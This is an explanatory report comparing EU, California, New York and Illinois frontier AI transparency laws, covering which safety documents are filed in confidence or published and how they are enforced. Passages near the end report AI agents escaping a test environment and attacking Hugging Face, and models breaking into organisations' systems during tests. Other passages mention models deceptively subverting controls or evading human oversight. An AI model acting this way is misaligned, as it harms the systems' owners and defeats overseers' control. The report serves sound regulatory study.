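# Public disclosure and confidential filing in frontier AI transparency laws

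## The laws, the documents and who reads them

Frontier AI transparency laws require developers of the most capable AI models to write down how they assess and limit severe risks, and to share some of this with a public authority, the public, or both. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois each have such a law. The oldest duties date from August 2025, and those of New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027.

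The laws have fairly similar rules on what a developer must write but differ much more on who may read it. Suppose a large company that has signed the EU's code of practice releases a new model in Europe and California on the same day. Before the release, it sends a long file on the model to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. According to METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models and keeps a running guide to these laws, the file covers the model's architecture and capabilities, the analysis of its risks, the measures against them, and the company's case that the remaining risk is acceptable. For California, the company posts a report on its own website by the day of release, and this report can summarise the risk assessments and their results instead of giving them in full. The public and California's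 officials both read this shorter report.

### The five instruments

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. One part of it covers general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies must meet that part's safety and security duties if their model took more than 10^25 operations (single arithmetic steps, usually abbreviated as FLOP) to train. Lawmakers use this total as a rough measure of how capable a model is, but the AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. Companies have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

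The July 2025 Code of Practice sets out steps a company can take to show that it meets the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable ones. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter, and Meta has declined to sign the Code. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance some other way. According to the guidelines quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), such a company should explain its measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how it complies. Declining to sign therefore changes how documents reach the AI Office, but probably doesn't reduce their number.

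California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American state law aimed specifically at frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That count includes later fine-tuning, according to *California's SB 53* from the Future of Privacy Forum. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and most of the duties apply only to these large developers.

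The commentaries disagree about who must publish a report with each new model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, every frontier developer must do so, and the report must include summaries of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments. METR describes the whole report, including the summaries, as a duty of large developers. METR's reading seems better, at least for the summaries, because they concern assessments that a developer carries out under its safety framework, and only large developers must have one.

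Much of the commentary on New York's RAISE Act describes a version that has since been amended. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that spent $100 million or more on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and then, on 27 March 2026, signed a chapter amendment, the New York procedure by which a governor negotiates changes to a bill as a condition of signing it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) treats the amended text as the final version. According to METR's guide, the act now has the same scope as SB 53, but with a more detailed framework and faster incident reporting. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official text published by the New York State Senate.

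Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same thresholds. It too takes effect on 1 January 2027, but two of its main requirements, the safety framework and a yearly independent audit, do not apply until 1 January 2028. From 2027, a large frontier developer must have a disclosure statement on file with the state before it may operate a frontier model there.

The thresholds cover different companies. A firm that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations must produce a full set of documents under EU law but none under the three state laws. A firm with $200 million in revenue that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report incidents to California but need not publish a framework.

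The laws also cover different risks. The state laws address catastrophes that kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, through cyberattacks or serious crimes that an AI system commits on its own, or through a model escaping its developer's control. The EU uses the term "systemic risk", and the Code's list adds harmful manipulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine state, European and voluntary schemes, concludes that the EU regime is broader than every state law in the models, risks and harms it covers. The EU regime also makes the least information public by default.

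### The documents and their readers

The main documents fall into four kinds. One is the safety framework, in which a developer describes how it assesses and limits severe risks. The EU calls it a Safety and Security Framework, and the states call it a frontier AI framework. A developer writes it for its models in general and revises it from time to time.

A report on a model covers only that model and accompanies its release. The EU version is the Safety and Security Model Report (model report for short), the long file in the example above. The state version is the transparency report, which a developer publishes with a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers already usually publish a document called a system card with a new model, and it can serve as the transparency report.

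A developer files an incident report to notify the authorities that something has gone wrong. The states call such an event a "critical safety incident", which covers death or injury from loss of control of a model, a catastrophic risk that comes to pass, and a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls. Kodama and Chen note that deceptive behaviour in a test designed to draw it out does not count. The EU's "serious incident" is broader and includes serious harm to fundamental rights, property or the environment. For example, theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, is a serious incident in the EU in its own right, but in California it becomes reportable as a critical safety incident once death or injury results.

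The internal-use assessment, the least familiar of the four, covers catastrophic risk from models that a company uses internally, which may include models nobody outside the company has seen. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer sends the state a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it has communicated in writing.

The public is the widest group of readers, and a developer can't choose who is in it. Researchers, journalists and customers can read a page on a company's website, but so can competitors and people looking for weaknesses.

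The supervising authority is the body that receives a developer's filings. In the EU, this is the AI Office, which also enforces the rules. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the filings, and the Attorney General goes to court over violations. In New York, incident reports go to the Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, they go to the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and to the Attorney General.

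Other public bodies sometimes see documents or facts too. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the state laws require the developer to disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency. Federal officials receive information separately, through voluntary agreements. CSIS reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to assess models before release. None of the five instruments governs what information is shared under these agreements.

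Outside reviewers are evaluators and auditors who get more information from a developer than the public does. They are not officials, though a law may require a developer to hire them, as SB 315 will from 2028.

### Who gets what by default

The table shows how each document is ordinarily treated. Documents marked "Published" may be redacted, meaning that passages are removed in a way that leaves a visible gap. Where a cell has two entries, the first is for the full document and the second is for a shorter public version. The Code requires a developer to publish the shorter version only if, and only as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

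| Document | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | filed in confidence; published in summary | published | published | published |
| Report on a model | filed in confidence; published in summary | published | published | published |
| Incident report | filed in confidence | filed in confidence | filed in confidence | filed in confidence |
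| Internal-use assessment | not required | filed in confidence | filed in confidence | filed in confidence |

Some entries in the table are more certain than others. The New York and Illinois entries for internal use rest on METR's finding that those laws impose the same obligations as California's, apart from the differences it lists. The EU entry in that row means only that METR's guide shows no separate filing on internal use, though a model report may still cover the subject.

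Every regime in the table, whether a state's or the EU's, mixes publication with confidential filing. They differ in which documents are public by default and in whether the authority sees a fuller version than the public does.

The second difference is that the EU's regulator starts from a fuller file than California's does, even though California requires more public disclosure. The AI Office receives the whole framework and the whole model report. For the equivalent state documents, METR's guide mentions no duty to send officials a fuller version than the published one. Even the internal-use filing that California receives in confidence is a summary. The European public, however, may get nothing from a developer who judges that no summary is necessary.

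This also qualifies CSIS's finding that all the schemes it compared share four obligations, one of which is to publish the safety framework, redacted or summarised. That description fits the state laws well but the EU's only loosely, because a duty to publish a summary where necessary is much weaker than a duty to publish the document.

California's default follows from the purpose of its law. In the text of SB 53, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the legislature states its intent "to create more transparency" and adds that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. The statute relies on publication and leaves much of the judgement about risk to the companies. Under the Code, companies justify that judgement to a regulator.

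### Federal law at the end of 2026

All of this would change for the three states if Congress passed a law that displaced theirs, which American lawyers call preemption. Congress had not done so by the beginning of December 2026. CSIS recounts that Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and then dropped it. Since then the main attempts have come from the executive branch, and none of them is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order of December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, a White House legislative framework of March 2026, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July.

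On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a broader Super Intelligence Task Force, which takes over the earlier task force's work. According to the National Law Review's summary, the founding memorandum assigns the new body to coordinate the department's civil litigation on the subject, so a suit against one of the frontier laws remains possible. Lawsuits can also matter without a judgment. Colorado rewrote its AI law, which is of a different kind, in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the pending suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

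The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It uses the 10^26 threshold. As introduced, it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting, outside audits and transparency about risk, which are nearly all that the state laws cover. The wording does not make clear whether "new" would spare existing laws. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would instead keep state laws more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text has yet to appear. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without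 him. The Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

Even with a floor, someone would have to decide when one transparency law is more protective than another. The table suggests this could be awkward, because a law that sends full documents to a regulator protects people in different ways from one that publishes redacted documents.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel in Washington on 1 December at which Utah legislator Doug Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months. The head of a privacy group did not expect one within a year either. Fiefia plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. Michigan and Massachusetts also have frontier bills, at earlier stages.

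## What the EU AI Office receives and what the public can read

In the EU, the difference between what the regulator reads and what the public reads comes mostly from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues). Its Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, each made up of numbered measures. Commitment 1 covers the safety framework, Commitment 7 the model report, and Commitment 10 record-keeping and publication. The commitments bind only the companies that have signed the Code, called "signatories".

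### From the framework to the six-monthly update

The AI Office receives the safety framework first. Under Measure 1.4, a signatory gives the office unredacted access within five business days of confirming the framework, which means completing its internal approvals. The same deadline applies to every later update. The framework has to set out how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, usually with tiers of model capability. It also includes the company's estimate of when it will build a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached.

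At least once a year, the company must check whether it has followed its framework, and record any lapses and the reasons for them. The results seem to stay inside the company, because Measure 1.4 covers only the framework and its updates. An official who wants the record of lapses probably has to ask for it.

The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market. Measure 7.7 lets the company redact only what national security laws require it to. That exception could apply, for example, to an American developer whose weapons tests involve classified material. The company may send the report through a secure channel or provide a link to a public page, so it may publish the full report.

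A signatory that sends an interim report without delay can file up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the company's justification for accepting the risks and any news that changes the wider risk landscape, but the full evaluation results can follow later. A model may therefore be on sale in Europe for up to three weeks while the regulator has the company's conclusion but not most of the evidence for it.

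A company that releases its first covered model on Monday 1 March 2027 must confirm its framework by 15 February, two weeks before the release, and get it to the AI Office by 22 February. If the company notified the Commission early that its model met the criteria for systemic risk, it must confirm the framework sooner, within four weeks of that notice. The model report is due on 1 March, or by 22 March if the office accepts a delay. The company can release the model without waiting for officials to read or approve the report.

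If the model is still among the company's most capable on the market six months later, Measure 7.6 requires an updated report by 1 September. The company can skip this update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one for every risk identified. This last category also affects publication.

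A company must also update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. A serious incident or near miss is one example, even if it involved only a similar model. If the company changes the model, say by giving it new tools, it must finish the update before putting the changed version on the market. The AI Office gets access to each update within five business days of its confirmation.

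### What a model report contains

Under Measure 7.1, the company describes in broad terms the model's architecture, its training method and data, and how people use the model, including any use in developing or overseeing other models. The company also supplies its specification of how the model should behave and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions the model receives before a user writes anything.

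Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including the safety margin it has allowed. The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail. These conditions give officials something specific to hold the company to, because any of them occurring is a ground for updating the report. Finally, the company must explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

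Measure 7.3 covers most of the evidence. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks and explains how the company ran and scored the tests. It also covers "elicitation", which means drawing out a model's full abilities so that a test doesn't underestimate them. The company then compares the risk when its safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model.

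For each relevant evaluation, the company attaches at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Officials can learn things from these that a score doesn't show, such as whether a model failed a test about pathogens because it lacked the knowledge or because it refused to answer. Refusal is much less reassuring if someone can remove it. Five samples may reveal a badly broken test, but they are far too few to check a score. The AI Office can ask for more, but it still depends on the company to draw them honestly.

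The same measure covers security and future plans. The company names the kinds of attacker it aims to keep out, describes all its protections, and explains any departure from those the Code lists. It also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how later versions' capabilities may differ. This information would be useful to anyone trying to steal the model or compete with the company.

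Under Measure 7.4 the company attaches available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality duties allow. If no outside evaluator tested the model, the company must justify that. Under Measure 7.5 it also reports information that may matter well beyond the one model, such as a much more efficient architecture, a technique that makes it easier to spread training across many sites, or signs that people find the model's written reasoning harder to follow. An official who reads several companies' reports could notice a trend that no single company would see and that a reader of public summaries could hardly detect.

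The AI Office sees some records only if it asks for them. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to write detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how the model fits into larger AI systems, its evaluations and its safety measures, and to keep them for at least ten years after release. Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions about risk and their reasons for choosing particular practices, though they may wait for a request before compiling these. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act cover everything they send.

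### When the public gets a summary

Measure 10.2, on public transparency, is one paragraph long, and nearly every clause in it narrows what a company has to publish. It begins by requiring signatories to publish "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", a condition that determines both whether a company has to publish anything and how much.

Publication is rarely necessary on a narrow reading, because the AI Office has the full report and independent evaluators have usually tested the model, so the company can assess and reduce the risk without telling anyone else. On a wider reading, it is often necessary, because outside researchers catch errors that companies and officials miss, and businesses that build on a model need to know how its safeguards can fail.

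The principles in the Code's opening recitals favour the wider reading. Signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and the importance of engaging academics and civil society, and they agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. But "necessary" is stricter than "useful", so a company that prefers the narrow reading has an arguable case.

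If the company publishes anything, it publishes "a summarised version" of the framework or the model report. It removes sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine its safety or security measures. Unlike redactions, these removals need not leave a visible gap. The summary of a model report must at least give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safety and security measures in place. It need not include the company's justification for going ahead, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, or any test samples. Measure 10.2 sets no minimum content for the framework summary.

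The last clauses exempt "similarly safe or safer" models. To use this exemption, a company compares its model with a "safe reference model". The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

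A company's most capable new model will rarely pass this test, because it will usually score higher than any earlier model. The exemption is more useful for smaller and cheaper models. It applies to frameworks only if all of a company's models qualify, which rules out most frontier companies.

However, a company can exempt a new model from publication by comparing it with an old one for which it never had to file a model report or publish a summary under the Code. A model can serve as the reference for this comparison if the company has completed the Code's full risk assessment for it and the AI Office has received its model report. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can also serve if the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

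Appendix 2 defines similar safety separately for each risk, so a model may qualify for cyberattacks and fail for biological weapons. The exemption from six-monthly updates applies only when a model qualifies for every identified risk, but Measure 10.2 does not say this. The sensible reading is that the same condition applies, since otherwise a company could avoid disclosing a new danger because an unrelated one had stayed the same.

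### Who decides what is necessary

The company initially decides whether to publish a summary. Measure 10.2 doesn't require it to consult the AI Office, publish its reasons for not publishing a summary, or even announce that it has made a decision. Someone who finds no summary on a company's website can't tell whether the company judged one unnecessary, relied on the exemption or broke its commitment.

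The AI Office is in a better position to check. It has the full report, and it can use Measure 10.1 to ask for the company's decisions and the grounds for them. It is less clear what the office can do about a wrong decision, because the duty to publish a summary is in the Code but not in the Act. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and that breaking one of the Code's measures doesn't by itself prove a violation. The Commission would probably have to argue that the company, by withholding the summary, had failed to mitigate systemic risk as Article 55 requires. That would be hard to argue if the office had held the full report all along.

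The AI Office seems more likely to apply pressure in private. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, it has relied mainly on technical compliance dialogues with companies since 2025 and expects these to intensify after August 2026. If a dispute became formal, the Commission could demand documents, test the model and open proceedings. The procedure for testing and proceedings is set out in a regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

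The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites complaints from companies that build AI systems on someone else's model and believe its provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55. Article 89(2) gives the right to complain to these companies, but not to the researchers and journalists who are most likely to notice a missing summary.

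### What the Act itself makes public

Two items become public under the Act even if a company considers publication unnecessary. One is a summary of the content used to train the model, which Article 53(1)(d) requires. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish one, including providers of free and open-source models. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The summary mainly helps copyright holders find out whether a company trained on their work, and it reveals little about how dangerous the model is or how well the company has tested it.

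The other item is a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date while protecting trade secrets. The Act sets no deadline for the first version. The list is modestly useful because it shows the public which models are subject to the safety duties. Without it, outsiders have to work this out from estimates of training compute and companies' announcements.

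### Companies that have not signed

A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, does not have to submit a model report in the Code's format on release day, and Measure 10.2 does not apply to it. Articles 53 and 55 still require it to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, evaluate its covered models, reduce their systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

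The AI Office promised signatories of the Code somewhat gentler treatment during the first year of the rules, which ended on 2 August 2026. According to Commission text carried by EUbusiness, the office would work closely with providers that year, "in particular" those who adhere to the Code.

For the European public, the difference between a signatory and a non-signatory is small. A signatory publishes a safety summary if it considers one necessary, while a non-signatory publishes one if it wants to or if another law, such as SB 53, requires something similar.

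### The information requests of 2026

Before August 2026, the Commission relied on companies to volunteer anything they had not already agreed to provide. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered officials access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while Anthropic had not given them access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it.

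The Commission used its new powers within the month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that it had sent its first binding requests for information that week. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, which is hard to reconcile with a report published three days earlier. Under Article 91, companies must supply what the Commission asks for, and they risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it still doesn't reply.

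One set of requests concerned safety and security, and the other concerned copyright and missing training summaries. Reports differ on how many companies received them. Euractiv and Mondaq both report more than 30 in the copyright group alone. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later said about ten companies were asked about security and about twenty about copyright. Her figures fit better with the Commission's statement of 1 September. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reports that the statement gave a total of more than 30 companies across both subjects.

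At first, the Commission did not name the recipients or say which countries they were in. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request. Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received one.

The security questions covered how companies protect their models from theft by people or AI, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use of their models after release. A full model report should already answer much of this, at least on security and evaluators' access. But some recipients have probably never filed one, either because they did not sign the Code or because they had little contact with the office. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some for months.

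That explanation doesn't apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, because both have signed. In the summer before their cases, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

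Constantin also reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, since it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Signatories accept in the Code's recitals that they should manage risk throughout development, including before release, but it is doubtful whether a voluntary commitment can extend the Commission's powers. The AI Office may also have no report on a model that escapes during testing, because the model report is not due until release.

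According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, all the companies had replied to the August requests by early November, and the office was analysing the answers. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

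Virkkunen explained the reason in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She confirmed that both companies had filed incident reports but said that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. This is a serious weakness in a system built on confidential filing, because the AI Office is supposed to know more than the public does but was partly relying on news reports. She also described requests for information as the usual first step, with investigations still possible, so the Euronews report in October that the Commission was "investigating" the two companies probably referred to the requests.

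Civil society groups want the Commission to go further. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain ask EU leaders to fully enforce the Act and the Code, with model evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

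That would require staff, and before the enforcement powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

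## What California, New York and Illinois make developers publish

California requires large frontier developers to post their safety frameworks on their websites, whereas the European public may never see even a summary of one. Under section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, the core of SB 53, each of these developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A developer can therefore break the law by publishing no framework or by failing to follow the one it publishes.

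### The published framework

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

1. building national, international and industry standards into the framework
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has them
3. applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
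5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing the company internally so that staff carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

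The section lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, and the word "approaches" probably allows a company to write that it rarely uses outside evaluators. The company must still address catastrophic risk, because the full act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating that risk.

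The company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't define "material" or set a standard for the justification.

The 30-day deadline can fall after a model's release. Suppose a company promises in its framework to have outsiders test any model that passes its threshold for biological weapons. The company drops this promise on 20 February 2027 and releases such a model on 1 March. It has until 22 March, three weeks after the release, to publish the change and explain it. The transparency report is due on release day and must state to what extent outside evaluators took part. An attentive reader could therefore notice that nobody outside the company had tested the model, but might have to wait for the explanation.

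SB 53 has no grace period for the framework, so large developers had about three months between Newsom's signature and 1 January 2026 to publish one on their websites. In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledged that publishing a framework was already a voluntary "industry best practice" among the major developers, but objected that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. A company with a suitable policy could keep it, retitle it if it wished, and add whatever the ten topics required.

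For such a company, the main change on 1 January 2026 was probably that the Attorney General could now take it to court for departing from its published policy. Before then, it risked only some embarrassment. A framework posted that day is due for its first yearly review by the time New York's law takes effect.

### The transparency report

In the transparency report, which is due by the day of release, every frontier developer, large or not, must include:

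- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use

Only large frontier developers must also publish information about how dangerous the model is, which the items above do not cover. Each must add four summaries, covering the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework for this model.

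Every frontier developer must publish a report, as the Future of Privacy Forum says, but METR correctly notes that only large ones must summarise their risk assessments.

The act sets no minimum length for the summaries. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply with the item on evaluators by saying so in one sentence. The summaries cover only the assessments that the company made under its framework, so the report can be short if the framework calls for few tests. The company also decides, in its framework, how much a model must change before it needs a new report. A company that requires a larger change will publish fewer reports.

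Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model they keep in-house, however capable it is. They must publish one only when they deploy a model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, not counting access given mainly to develop or evaluate it. For in-house models, the public can read only the general policy on internal use in the developer's framework.

A company can put the required information in a larger document, such as a system card. Developers that already publish system cards need only check that the card contains every item. Readers, however, may have to find four summaries in a long document that also covers the model's performance at coding and mathematics. The legislature wrote in its findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but the act standardises only the list of contents, so two companies can comply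 with reports that are very hard to compare.

### How publication becomes enforceable

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document or comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. If the company in the earlier example had left its promise of outside testing in place but released the model without the tests, the Attorney General would only have to prove that the company broke its promise, not that the model was dangerous.

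A $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size. It is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and the EU's maximum fine is many times higher. The act doesn't explain how courts should count violations, so a company that breaks the same promise for six models might face one penalty or six.

The act also forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. The rule isn't limited to the documents the act requires, so it should also apply to a blog post or an executive's testimony. If the company in the example wrote in its system card that it had followed its framework, it would probably commit a second violation.

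The rule does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that tests a model carefully and reports that the model can't help with biological weapons has a good defence if this later turns out to be wrong. If a spokesperson sincerely claims that the company ran every required test, but never asked the team responsible, the claim is honest but probably not reasonable.

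Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer therefore faces no penalty for breaching these duties unless the Attorney General can use another law against it.

Enforcement also gives companies a reason to write loosely. If a company promises to run a named set of tests before every release, a breach is easy to prove, but a promise to "consider further testing where appropriate" is hard to break. The more seriously companies take the risk of a lawsuit, the more their lawyers will prefer vague wording. The amount of detail the law requires therefore affects how much of a framework anyone can enforce.

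### Why California chose publication

California first considered a law that set a standard, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, to be able to shut it down, and to put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audit. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. Governor Newsom vetoed it. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 2025 hearing, he agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe but wanted a law based on empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

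He then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The committee describes SB 53, also by Wiener, as an attempt to put the group's recommendations into law with a "light-touch approach" built on transparency. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless the legislature amended it.

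SB 53 holds a developer accountable for describing its safeguards honestly and following them, whereas SB 1047 would have held it accountable for whether they were good enough. Two companies can therefore set very different thresholds for the same danger and both comply with SB 53.

The case for the lighter duty, to publish, rests on what the committee, following the *International AI Safety Report*, calls the "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act on weak evidence may write useless rules, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late. A publication duty burdens developers less than a fixed standard if the fears turn out to be exaggerated. It also gives lawmakers information they can use to write a standard later.

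A company with poor practices can describe them and carry on. Publishing practices topic by topic helps only if someone reads the result and can put pressure on the company. The developer also controls much of the evidence that lawmakers would use to write a stricter rule. SB 53 leaves too much to companies' existing practices to work as a safety standard, but it does stop a company from claiming one practice in public and following another in private.

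California's July 2025 draft would have made companies publish considerably more than the final act does. New York's later law includes a little of what California removed.

| Subject | California draft, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of practices in the framework | "in specific detail" | how the developer "approaches" each topic | "in detail", how it "handles" each topic |
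| Risk assessments of a released model | results | summaries of assessments and results | same as SB 53 |
| Outside evaluators | their results, their access and any limits on what they could disclose | extent of their involvement | same as SB 53 |
| Reasons for releasing a model that would pose a catastrophic risk | published | not listed | not listed |
| Internal-use assessments | published | summaries filed in confidence | summaries filed in confidence |

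The final act cut the draft's rules on outside evaluators more than any others. A reader of the disclosures required by the draft could have learned, for example, that an evaluator had four days with a model and needed the company's permission to publish its findings, but under the final act the company might write only that an outside evaluator took part.

The final act expressly requires companies to comply with their published protocols and bans false statements about compliance. The committee's summary of the draft includes neither rule, only a requirement to write, implement and publish the protocols. The legislature asked for less information than the draft did but made the disclosure rules easier to enforce. The committee had proposed yearly outside audits from 2030, citing the expert group's support for third-party assessment, but the final act doesn't require them.

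### New York's section 1421

New York's governor, Hochul, wanted the RAISE Act to match California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had criticised the original bill for lacking specificity, and that the amendments addressed this by aligning it with SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two laws' required frameworks and transparency reports "identical", but METR describes New York's framework as more detailed.

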